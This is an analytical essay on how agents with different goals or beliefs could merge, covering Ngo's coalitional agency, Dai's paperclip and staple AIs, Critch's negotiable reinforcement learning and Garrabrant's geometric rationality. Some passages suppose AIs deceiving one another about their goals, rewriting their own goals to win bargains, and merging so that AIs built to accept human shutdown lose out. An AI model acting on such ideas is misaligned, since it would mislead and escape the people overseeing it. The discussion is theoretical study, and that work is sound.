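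Ngo illustrates this with a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions and they don't always have time to talk first, their choices will sometimes clash. The couple could avoid these clashes by letting one spouse decide everything while giving due weight to the other's interests. But neither would accept that arrangement, because a spouse with complete power would have little reason to keep giving weight to the other's interests. Both prefer to keep some power and put up with some inefficiency. Ngo concludes that agents who can build a merged agent only from existing agents need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

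### Coalitions as incentive-compatible procedures

Ngo calls his alternative coalitional agency. A coalition is a decision procedure that its members run together, and it should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. His best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. A cutter who makes two pieces she values equally gets half of the cake's value to her whichever piece the other person takes, and nobody has to report a utility function.

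Even cut-and-choose does not always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob wants only the chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can cut a piece containing just over half the chocolate and nothing else. Bob takes it because the rest contains less chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. If she doesn't know Bob's tastes, she may cut across both flavours so that each of them gets half the chocolate and half the vanilla. This division is not on the Pareto frontier, because giving Bob all the chocolate and Alice all the vanilla would be better for Bob and no worse for her. Cut-and-choose lets Alice secure half the cake, but it can still produce an inefficient division like this one.

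Ngo favours combining values by random ballot, which selects each option with probability equal to its share of the votes. A voter has no reason to lie about their favourite, because voting for anything else only makes the favourite less likely. With two equal voters this is a fair coin toss between their favourites. It suits the single treat but does badly with the cake, because each child would vote to have all of it.

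The full proposal applies to the parts of a single mind as well as to groups of agents. Ngo would combine the parts' forecasts through a prediction market and choose actions through auctions. In the auctions, parts would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. He argues that a rational part would never bid more than the reward it expects. A reader objected that it might, if misleading the others would benefit it later.

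A procedure like this may have no identifiable beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo hypothesizes that expected utility maximizers bargaining over procedures would often settle on something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. One could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and has not yet shown that bargaining would produce such a combination.

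Sudhir agrees that agency may emerge from coalitions but rejects Ngo's definition. He appeals to the revelation principle, a result in economics. For any procedure in which people act strategically, one can design another that asks them for their true preferences and then plays their strategies for them. They have no reason to lie, since the new procedure already does what they would have done. Almost any procedure therefore has an incentive-compatible equivalent, so Sudhir argues that the definition does not tell us which groups are agents.

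He also thinks Ngo confuses mechanisms with outcomes. A weighted sum describes the outcome a group reaches, and the group can get there without asking people for their utilities. A market, for example, can reach a Pareto-efficient outcome this way if it has perfect competition, no transaction costs and no private information. Sudhir would treat lying and mistrust as costs that make a coalition less like a single agent. He thinks a more interesting limitation is that the weighted-sum model covers only expected utility maximizers, not agents with limited powers of reasoning.

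His distinction is useful, but it does not show that the ideal merger is achievable in the cases that worry Ngo, where members have private information. The honest version of a wasteful procedure gives the same results as the original, so it is just as wasteful. Ngo is right that agents who cannot check each other's goals may have to accept an outcome short of the frontier.

### Jointly supervised construction

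AIs might be able to solve the problem of broken promises in a way people can't. In a reply to Ngo, Dai described an idea he calls secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman's discussion of merging AIs on the SL4 list. Suppose one AI wants to prove to another that it runs a certain program. It agrees to be replaced by a new AI, and the two watch the new one being built to confirm that it runs that program. The old AI then hands over all its resources and shuts down.

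The same method can enforce a coin toss. The paperclip and staple AIs put their resources under the control of a process they both supervise. The process tosses the coin, builds the winner's maximizer and gives it all the resources. The loser can't fight the result because it has already given up its resources. If it kept them until after the toss, it could still refuse to hand them over. The AIs must also be willing to let a successor replace them, an assumption that participants in an earlier thread noted.

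Ngo answered that this works only if the programs contain explicit utility functions that the AIs can combine. If each AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the AIs may be able to verify the program without knowing its goals. In an earlier thread, a commenter suggested that if each network computed a utility, the AIs could optimize a weighted average of the networks' outputs. But they would probably still have to look inside the networks to choose fair weights.

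Ngo also pointed out that an AI might change its goals to bargain better. Suppose an AI claims that it deserves more cake because it gets very angry without it. Even if the claim is false, the AI could build a replacement that does get angry and offer the replacement's program as proof. The extra cake might be worth more to the original AI than what it loses by changing its goals.

Dai accepted that a merger could not then rely on the goals an AI reports, or even on the goals it can prove it has now. Each side would have to find out the other's original goals, perhaps from training records. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI could put just as much effort into deceiving it. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable would also be weak evidence, since a later difference might be a sincere change or better concealment.

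Another commenter suggested that AIs might develop ways to open their internals to inspection on condition that the other side did the same. If that were possible, skill at deception would not matter, because two AIs could both give up deception and get a better deal. Nobody in the exchange showed that such inspection would work on the kinds of AI Ngo had in mind.

### Mistrust and the axiom

Even if Ngo is right about all these obstacles, they are not evidence against Independence. Someone who won't lend money to an unreliable friend can have ordinary preferences between lotteries. She refuses because she can't count on getting the lottery he promises. Likewise, both AIs in the paperclip example remain expected utility maximizers when they refuse a coin toss whose result the loser would ignore.

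The biscuit example shows that mistrust is a separate issue from Independence. If the mother cannot get the losing child to accept a coin toss, the toss is not available, and she may sensibly give each child a biscuit. No weighted sum of the children's utilities would make that choice, but she would still satisfy Independence if she assigned the biscuits a higher utility than giving the treat to either child. If she still chose the biscuits when she could enforce a toss, she would violate Ex-Ante Pareto, because each child would prefer the toss.

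Lack of trust can therefore explain why real groups don't maximize weighted sums, and it may explain why they keep courts, votes and vetoes. To argue against Independence, one needs a case where enforcement works, the frontier is flat, and the pair that chooses the coin toss counts as an agent.

### The advantage of simple goals

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs could probably cooperate much more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can, for example by combining their utility functions. He worries that an AI that could not merge would then be at a disadvantage, and gives the example of an AI designed to let people shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacked this feature or that answered to people in a different way.

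In his exchange with Ngo, Dai extended the concern to people. If agents with explicit utility functions merge easily, everyone else has an incentive to become that kind of agent, to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. People and the AIs working for them might do so before they understood what their utility functions should be. This concern is about which agents will prosper, so it would remain even if rationality did not require Independence.

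Ngo first thought that agents with explicit utility functions would be too uncompetitive for this to matter, just as hand-written symbolic AI cannot compete with neural networks. Then he thought of companies, which are easier to buy, sell and combine because they have something fairly close to an explicit goal, maximizing shareholder value. Royal marriages once united countries in a similar way, because the monarchs' interests stood in for the much messier interests of everyone else. Ngo also imagined a small council deciding the future of advanced AI. A dictator could commit a country to joining in return for a seat, while a democracy might be too divided over giving its current leader that much power.

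He concluded that legible goals, which others can easily understand and check, matter more for merging than whether an agent maximizes expected utility. A neural network might maximize expected utility in a way nobody could understand, which would make it difficult to merge with. Ngo accepted that he was looking for a way to get the benefits of simple, legible goals without the usual drawbacks.

Dai asked Ngo whether he had any reason to be optimistic. Ngo answered that the universe is large enough for many bargains to benefit everyone, and that few existing agents want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. He also suggested a "generational contract", in which powerful agents spend some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Another commenter objected that the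 size of the universe doesn't help if an agent's utility is linear in resources, because it always wants more. But the commenter thought people could compete without simplifying their goals. They could give an AI the fairly simple instruction to keep them alive and return the resources to them later, without first spelling out everything they wanted.

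## Merging agents that hold different beliefs

Unlike the paperclip and staple AIs, which wanted different things but agreed about the odds, the two AIs in the second example from Dai's 2008 message disagree about a fact. They find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. A plaque says that they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the probabilities an agent starts with.

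Acting alone, each AI would try its guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying and the dollar is worth only 2 elsewhere. If they merge into an expected utility maximizer whose probabilities are the average of theirs, the successor gives each guess a 0.45 chance of being right. A try is then worth 1.35, so the successor tries neither. (If each AI gave its remaining 10% to the other's guess, the average would be 0.5 and a try would be worth 1.5, which is still less than 2.) The AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

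### Judging each player by its own beliefs

Averaging is only one way to combine beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what policy two players should choose for a machine that will act for both of them. Each player scores a policy by its own expected utility, calculated with its own probabilities. The machine can toss a coin between policies, and the supporting-line argument never required the players to agree about probabilities, so it still applies. Leaving aside cases where one weight is zero, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes

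w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights, where E₁ is an expectation by player 1's beliefs and E₂ by player 2's.

Critch's main theorem describes how such a machine acts once it has observed something. Player 1's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, in which each observation o contributes P₁(o), the probability player 1 gave it, times player 1's expected utility after o. The machine can choose a different action after each observation, so after o it maximizes

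w₁P₁(o)·E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)·E₂[U₂ | o].

Each player's new weight is therefore the old weight times the probability that the player gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and the machine observes something to which player 1 gave probability 0.9 and player 2 gave 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Another observation with the same two probabilities would make the weights 0.9 and 0.1.

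This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which people normally use to update their confidence in hypotheses. A successor with averaged beliefs would also come to give player 1's forecasts three times as much weight as player 2's, but it would still weight both players' interests equally. Critch's machine also gives more weight to the interests of the player who forecast better. Critch admits this is somewhat counterintuitive and explains it as a bet.

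In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has utility 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green.

| Robot's rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
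| Fixed weight on Alice below 1/3: all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3: half each | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weight above 2/3: all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 27 |

The robot can give both of them 27 by shifting the weights when it sees the colour. If it starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and she gets the whole cake. No fixed weight gives both of them 27, even if the robot breaks ties according to the colour.

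Neither player cares what colour the cake is. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year makes no difference to anyone's plans, but the person who has to pay the winner needs to know it. If the players share the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights never change and the machine maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

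### Sharing out the safe

Dai's AIs can make a similar bet. Their successor tries both guesses and gives the contents to the AI whose guess opened the safe. Each AI again expects 2.7 by its own beliefs. A successor with equal weights would choose this plan, which scores 2.7, over keeping both dollars, which scores 2. The AIs do no better than they would alone, but they no longer have a reason to refuse a merger that saves them money in other ways.

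The solution works only if each AI wants the contents for itself. Suppose both just want the safe's contents recovered and don't care which of them has the contents or the dollars. They then have the same utility function, and a weighted sum of their two expectations is the expected utility under a weighted average of their beliefs. Critch's machine would therefore do the same as Dai's successor and try neither guess.

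In that case, however, the AIs should welcome the merger. If they acted separately, they would spend two dollars, worth 4, on contents worth 3, which both would regard as a waste. Each AI would most like to try only its own guess. It values that plan at 4.7, including the dollar saved, but the other AI values it at 2.3 at most. Keeping both dollars is worth 4 to each of them. So the AIs have a good reason to refuse the merger only when their interests conflict, and contingent shares then remove that reason.

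### Losing the bet, and lying about beliefs

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a move would fail one time in five.

When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, so eight of them multiplied it by about six. When moves were unreliable, the first one failed. The first principal had given failure no chance, so its weight fell to zero and stayed there.

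Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step, using 100 simulated runs from each position. In the reliable world, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A principal in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the bet needs to be enforced, like the coin toss between paperclips and staples.

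The players also have to reveal their beliefs, and in the cake example Alice can gain by lying about hers. Suppose she reports that red and green are equally likely, while Bob reports honestly. If the robot sees red, her weight is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her weight is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, which is just enough for half the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. This is a counterexample to a suggestion by a reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that the scheme discourages cheating because a player whose model predicts well gains influence. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he has not solved.

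He also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Dai's AIs guessed differently because they had seen different evidence, each should become less confident after learning the other's guess, and they might do better to trade information than to bet. Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often choose a fair arrangement over an efficient one that favours somebody else.

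### Independence survives

The axioms for lotteries assume known probabilities. When people dispute the probabilities of events, the standard framework is Leonard Savage's, which the statistician published in 1954. Agents in this framework choose between acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. The counterpart of Independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome does not affect which act is better.

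Critch's robot satisfies this principle. With equal starting weights, it ranks plans by

[0.9u_A(red) + 0.1u_B(red)] + [0.1u_A(green) + 0.9u_B(green)],

where u_A(red) is Alice's utility for what the plan does if the cake looks red, and so on. If two plans divide a green cake in the same way, the second bracket is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. It satisfies ordinary Independence too, because it values a coin toss between two plans at the average of their values, unlike a successor to the paperclip and staple AIs that insists on a toss.

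The robot also violates Savage's axioms P3 and P4. P3 requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, but the robot would rather give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. P4 requires that the event an agent prefers to bet on not depend on the prize, but the robot would bet on red if the prize were for Alice and on green if the same prize were for Bob. We therefore can't consistently infer from its choices which colour it thinks is more likely. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference aggregation under uncertainty*, argue that P3 and P4 are each incompatible with the strong Pareto property.

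We can still describe the robot as an expected utility maximizer with a state-dependent utility function, but this doesn't determine its probabilities. The first bracket could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of twice the bracket, or a probability of 0.8 times a utility of 1.25 times the bracket. With a matching change to the second bracket, the robot's choices are the same. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin found that conflicts between group rationality and the Pareto principle disappear if utility can depend on the state in any way. But he thought this gave up too much of the Bayesian theory, which is supposed to say what an agent believes. When he added assumptions that fix the probabilities, versions of the conflict came back, though only under stronger technical conditions.

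Critch restores a single set of probabilities with an imaginary coin. The coin determines both how the world works and whose utility function is correct, and the starting weights are the machine's probabilities for the two sides of the coin. As the machine learns which player's account of the world is right, it also "learns" whose goals to pursue. Critch calls the coin a fiction but suggests that something similar might happen in people who feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world.

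### Why the group cannot have one belief and one utility

For the robot to have a single probability function and a utility function that doesn't depend on the colour, both brackets would have to be multiples of the same utility function. Let Alice's and Bob's starting weights be w₁ and w₂. The brackets become

0.9w₁u_A + 0.1w₂u_B for red, and
0.1w₁u_A + 0.9w₂u_B for green.

Relative to Bob's utility, Alice's counts 81 times as much in the first expression as in the second. If their utilities really differ, the two expressions can match only when one person's weight is zero, which makes the other a dictator. The conflict also disappears if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, which is Harsanyi's case, or the same utility function, as when Dai's AIs both wanted only to have the contents recovered.

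Economists have proved much more general versions of this result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, showed that no procedure that combines the members' beliefs into a group belief and, separately, their values into a group value can both respect unanimous preferences and avoid a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, considered one fixed set of members who all satisfy Savage's axioms. If the group must also satisfy them and be indifferent whenever every member is, then sufficiently varied beliefs or utilities lead to some form of dictatorship. A stronger Pareto condition rules out even a dictator, because a dictator ignores the others' preferences when he is indifferent. The group can then meet all the conditions only if the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

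Giving up the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of Independence, does not help much in merging agents with different beliefs. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considered a wide class of preferences, including many alternatives to expected utility, and found that consistent aggregation was still impossible unless everyone maximized expected utility and held the same beliefs. Disagreement about facts is therefore a poor argument against Independence. An agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle and still serve members with different beliefs, and violating it would not give the group a coherent belief of its own.

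### Spurious unanimity

These results all require the group to respect its members' unanimous preferences, even when the members have incompatible reasons for them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object to this requirement with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has utility 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for being killed. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.1 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. But they can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out.

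In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) calls this kind of agreement spurious. He argues that an outside observer has no reason to adopt a unanimous preference unless the people who hold it also share their reasons for it. Each duellist may be rational and have good grounds for his choice. The problem arises only when an observer tries to combine their preferences.

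The agreements over the cake and the safe are spurious in the same way. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but under any single belief about the colour, one of them can expect no more than 15 and would do better with half the cake. At most one of Dai's AIs has the right combination, so under any single belief, at least one AI can expect no more than 1.5 from trying both guesses and should have kept its dollar. The averaged successor, which the AIs rejected, avoids this.

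Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. Each member and the group can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The result is essentially Dai's averaged successor.

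Pivato and Tchouante point out that averaging beliefs fits badly with Bayesian updating. If a successor averaged the players' beliefs equally and then made the observation to which they gave probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, it would weight their updated beliefs 0.75 to 0.25. Someone who averaged the players' beliefs only after the observation would weight them equally. Pivato and Tchouante also think that one theorem shouldn't settle both what a group should believe and whose welfare it should promote, because these are separate questions.

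Others keep the full Pareto condition. Sprumont (2018) argues that it is dangerous to override a preference that everyone shares when nobody's probabilities can be wrong. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose a compromise. They trace the conflict to a second principle, that a group should prefer a plan whose result it likes better in every state. An equal-weight group would rather split the cake whether it turns out red or green, yet both members want the bet. They only require the group to prefer a plan when every member prefers it and the group likes its result better in every state. Their group's value function combines a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities, like Critch's, with an expected utility calculated from the group's own belief and utility function.

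The objection from spurious unanimity is weaker for a voluntary merger than for a government. A government can forbid the duel because it knows that the two men cannot both be right. But two AIs deciding whether to merge have only their own beliefs to go on, and each will compare the successor with what it expects to get alone. Telling Dai's AIs that their agreement is spurious would not persuade either to accept 2 instead of 2.7, unless it also made them less sure of their guesses.

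## Garrabrant's argument from fairness between an agent's parts

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs can agree to toss a coin, but each would rather get its own way, so critics can call the agreement a treaty and deny that it is anyone's preference. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, describes an agent that does prefer the toss. In his November 2022 forum post *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern), he rejects Independence because an agent with several parts may want to be fair to all of them, and he gives a formula for such an agent's preferences.

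### A geometric mean of expected utilities

Garrabrant's definition starts with a set of utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and a weight for each function. The weights add up to 1. To score a lottery, the agent works out its expected utility under each function, raises each result to the power of its weight, and multiplies:

V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ.

This is a weighted geometric mean, which for two functions with equal weights is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. An agent is geometrically rational if some set of functions and weights reproduces its ranking of lotteries. Garrabrant offers the definition only for use in his post and doesn't think it is good enough in general.

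If there is only one function, its weight is 1 and V is ordinary expected utility. An expected utility maximizer with finitely many outcomes can rescale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so it is geometrically rational. But some geometrically rational agents are not expected utility maximizers. For example, if the mother with one treat uses this rule with equal weights, she scores giving it to either child at 0, because the other child's expected utility is 0, and scores the fair toss at √(½ × ½), or ½.

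The rule is concave over lotteries for any number of functions. With two equal weights, the proof takes only a little algebra. Suppose lottery A gives the members expected utilities a₁ and a₂, and lottery B gives them b₁ and b₂. A mixture with probability p of A and q = 1 − p of B gives them pa₁ + qb₁ and pa₂ + qb₂. The product of these is

p²a₁a₂ + q²b₁b₂ + pq(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

The average of two non-negative numbers is never lower than the square root of their product, so a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ is at least 2√(a₁a₂b₁b₂). The whole expression is therefore at least (p√(a₁a₂) + q√(b₁b₂))². Taking square roots of both sides gives V(mixture) ≥ pV(A) + qV(B), which is the definition of concavity over lotteries. For a genuine mixture, the two sides are equal only when a₁b₂ = a₂b₁, so if A and B divide utility between the members in different proportions, the mixture scores higher than the weighted average of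 their scores.

Leaving out the square root would not change the ranking, but the product alone is not concave. An even mixture of a lottery that gives both members 1 and one that gives both 0 has a product of ¼, which is below ½, the average of the two lotteries' products.

### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Then Bob hears of a job in California that would let him try to save the world, and he has an 80% chance of getting an offer next week. California would be much better for Bob than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice.

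The couple will go to California if Bob gets the offer, but they also have to plan for the case where he doesn't. They reason that the plan already does a lot for Bob, since he will probably get California. So in fairness to Alice, they choose Atlanta as the fallback.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so these are illustrative. Alice's utilities are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.3 each for Boston and California. Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California. Alice and Bob have equal weights.

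| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.302 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but after mixing each with the same 80% chance of California, they prefer the plan with Atlanta. Even the weakest version of Independence forbids this reversal. With these utilities, the couple switch to Atlanta as soon as the chance of California passes one in eight.

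If they could also toss a weighted coin to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they would. When California is impossible, they prefer a one-third chance of Atlanta, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.4, for a product of 0.16. As the chance of California rises, they want a higher chance of Atlanta as the fallback. Once California is more than about 36% likely, they choose Atlanta outright as the fallback.

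The couple can tie their decision to a coin they have not yet seen. One of Garrabrant's readers objected that nobody can randomize their own actions, since people always know what they are doing, but accepted that an action may depend on information that has yet to arrive. In the main example the couple don't need a coin, because the uncertainty comes from Bob's prospective employer.

### How the chance of California changes the weights

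When the couple choose Atlanta over Boston, Alice gains as much expected utility as Bob loses. The amount is 0.3 when there is no chance of California and 0.06 when there is an 80% chance. A successor that added their utilities with equal weights would therefore be indifferent in both cases, and one with any other fixed weights would favour the same city in both.

The geometric mean depends on the proportion by which each person's utility changes. Moving from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to two fifths of what it was, so the product of their utilities falls. When California is likely, changing the fallback to Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth and lowers Bob's by a fifteenth, so the product rises.

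A little calculus gives the general pattern. If Alice expects x and Bob expects y, small changes dx and dy alter the product xy by

xy(dx/x + dy/y).

For small changes, the rule acts like a weighted sum in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person already expects. Under the plan with Boston as the fallback, Bob expects 0.90 and Alice 0.30, so a small gain for Alice counts three times as much as an equal loss for Bob. In an expected utility calculation, the 80% chance of California adds the same amount to both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Here it affects both people's weights, because it gives Bob much more than it gives Alice.

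The weights also explain the coin toss between Atlanta and Boston. If they go to Boston for certain, Bob expects 0.5 and Alice expects 0.3, so some chance of Atlanta is an improvement. At a one-third chance of Atlanta, they both expect 0.4 and their weights are equal. A higher chance would give Bob the larger weight, which is why going to Atlanta for certain is worse than going to Boston.

One can also write the geometric mean as the lowest of a collection of weighted sums, which is the general form of a concave function over lotteries. For two members with equal weights,

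√(xy) = the lowest value of ½(λx + y/λ) over all positive numbers λ.

When x and y are both positive, the sum is lowest at λ = √(y/x), where the two weights are inversely proportional to x and y. If Alice expects nothing and Bob expects something, the sums approach 0 as λ grows but never reach it.

### Nash bargaining and the choice of zero

With equal weights, Garrabrant's rule ranks lotteries as the Nash bargaining solution does. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, describes the model, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It consists of the pairs of expected utilities that two bargainers can reach by cooperating, along with the pair they get if they disagree. Nash proved that only one solution has these properties:

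- It is Pareto efficient.
- It treats the bargainers alike when their positions are the same.
- It does not depend on the scale of either utility function.
- It stays the same when options that the bargainers would not have chosen become unavailable.

Nash's solution chooses the pair that maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains over the disagreement outcome. Economists call the last property "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It concerns removing options and is different from the Independence axiom, which concerns mixing options with a common lottery. Nash's solution satisfies the property but violates the axiom.

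In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) arrives at the product another way. He imagines someone choosing for a group without knowing which member they are. A utilitarian would maximize the average of everyone's expected utilities, weighted by the chance of being each person, while an egalitarian would maximize the lowest expected utility. Both would need to put the utilities on a common scale, and a badly chosen scale lets one person dominate. If Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, the utilitarian gives him almost everything. If Oscar the Grouch's utility never rises above a tiny fraction of anybody else's, the egalitarian devotes almost everything to Oscar.

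Garrabrant thinks it may be possible to settle how likely one is to be each person and where to set the zero point of each person's utilities, but he has no direct way to find their scale. The geometric mean doesn't require the scale, because multiplying Bob's utilities by a million multiplies the product for every plan by a million and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

Garrabrant also proves that the option with the highest geometric mean satisfies both the utilitarian and the egalitarian if utilities are rescaled so that everyone expects exactly 1 from it. Near that point, the geometric mean and the weighted average change at the same rate. If another option had a higher average, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the geometric mean, which is already as high as possible. Nobody can rise above 1 without someone else falling below it, since that would also raise the average,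 so no option has a higher minimum. Alice and Bob's utilities for Atlanta and Boston need no rescaling for this to hold. Every mixture of the two cities gives a total of 0.8, and the one-third chance of Atlanta gives the highest minimum.

After a reader, Caspar Oesterheld, asked a question, Garrabrant corrected a claim about when this result singles out one option. With three or more people, several options can pass both tests on different scales, but only one can if everyone must also end up with the same utility.

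The choice of zero still matters. Garrabrant's claim that Bob has the stronger preference has to refer to ratios of utilities, because differences depend on the scale. Bob's utility in Boston is 2.5 times his utility in Atlanta, while Alice's in Atlanta is twice hers in Boston. If Alice's zero were 0.2 higher, she would have 0.4 in Atlanta and 0.1 in Boston. Atlanta would then win by 0.08 to 0.05, without any prospect of California.

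In the paperclip and staple case, pursuing paperclips has a 0.52 chance of success and pursuing staples 0.50. If zero utility means certain failure, a successor with Garrabrant's preferences scores either goal alone at 0 and a fair coin flip between them at √(0.26 × 0.25), or about 0.255, so it strictly prefers the coin. If zero utility instead means what each AI would get from a fight, the best odds for the coin change.

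| Zero point (paperclip AI, staple AI) | Chance of paperclips that both accept | Chance the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure: 0, 0 | Any | 50% |
| Evenly matched fight: 0.20, 0.20 | 38% to 60% | 49% |
| Paperclip AI stronger: 0.40, 0.05 | 77% to 90% | 83% |

In the last two rows, choosing one goal for certain would leave an AI worse off than fighting, so Nash's rule excludes it. The rule needs this restriction because multiplying two losses gives a positive number. Garrabrant's definition avoids negative numbers by using only utilities between 0 and 1.

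The rule is also less sensitive to small changes than a weighted sum is. If the chance of making staples rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum with about equal weights switches to staples every time. If utility is set to zero at certain failure, the geometric successor still flips a fair coin, because the change only rescales the staple AI's utility. De Clippel notes similarly that the bargainers' attitudes to risk don't affect Nash's solution when the agreement can only be a lottery between one bargainer's prize, the other's prize and nothing.

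Dai had asked for a general way of combining preferences that would select the coin toss and also give sensible results elsewhere, and the geometric mean is a good candidate. The odds still depend on who would win a fight, but after the merger no separate agents remain to fight, so the successor can keep its zero point permanently. Its preferences over lotteries are then as stable as any other agent's.

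### Why Kelly betting is a different case

In his posts on geometric rationality, Garrabrant also recommends Kelly betting, a method for deciding how much of one's money to stake. Suppose someone with $100 can make an even-money bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. To maximize her expected wealth, she should stake everything. Kelly's rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth, which means staking $20.

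Fairness between an agent's parts can produce the same stake. Suppose one part of the bettor predicts a win and controls 60% of her $100, and the other predicts a loss and controls 40%. Each part bets its whole share on its prediction. The $40 bet offsets $40 of the $60 bet, leaving a net stake of $20 on a win.

One reader asked how this fit with a definition that gives up Independence. Garrabrant replied that the definition was more about Nash bargaining, and that a Kelly bettor maximizes expected utility, with utility logarithmic in wealth. This utility is concave in wealth, so the bettor can be cautious without violating Independence.

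The difference arises because Kelly's rule takes the geometric mean across possible amounts of wealth, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, whereas Garrabrant's agent first takes an ordinary average across outcomes for each utility function, then takes a geometric mean across the functions. Another reader asked why Garrabrant did not use a geometric mean across outcomes. That would give a rule like Kelly's, which cannot produce a preference for randomizing. But it can violate the Continuity axiom, because even a tiny chance of an outcome with zero utility makes the whole score zero.

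### One person's competing preferences

Garrabrant used a married couple because the wish for fairness is easier to see there, but he thinks it also makes sense for one person to be fair to their different kinds of preferences. Someone who cares about her career and her family could act as Alice and Bob do, giving her family more when her career already has good prospects.

Another of his posts describes a person torn between playing video games and saving the world. She may be in any of five kinds of world, in which an hour's work is one, two, three, four or five times as likely to succeed. The part of her that wants to save the world has a weight of two thirds, and the part that wants to play has a weight of one third. They bargain over a single policy for all five worlds. The best policy is to work in the three worlds where work is most effective and play in the other two. This gives 3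 + 4 + 5 = 12 units of useful work and 2 of play. Work is squared because it has twice the weight of play, so the policy scores 12² × 2 = 288. Working in a fourth world would score 14² × 1 = 196, and working in only two would score 9² × 3 = 243.

The world's value makes no difference, because it only changes the scale of one part's utility. A weighted sum on the original scale might allow her no games, but one that valued a unit of play at 2.5 units of work would choose the same policy as bargaining. The example therefore supports bargaining between a person's desires but gives no reason to violate Independence.

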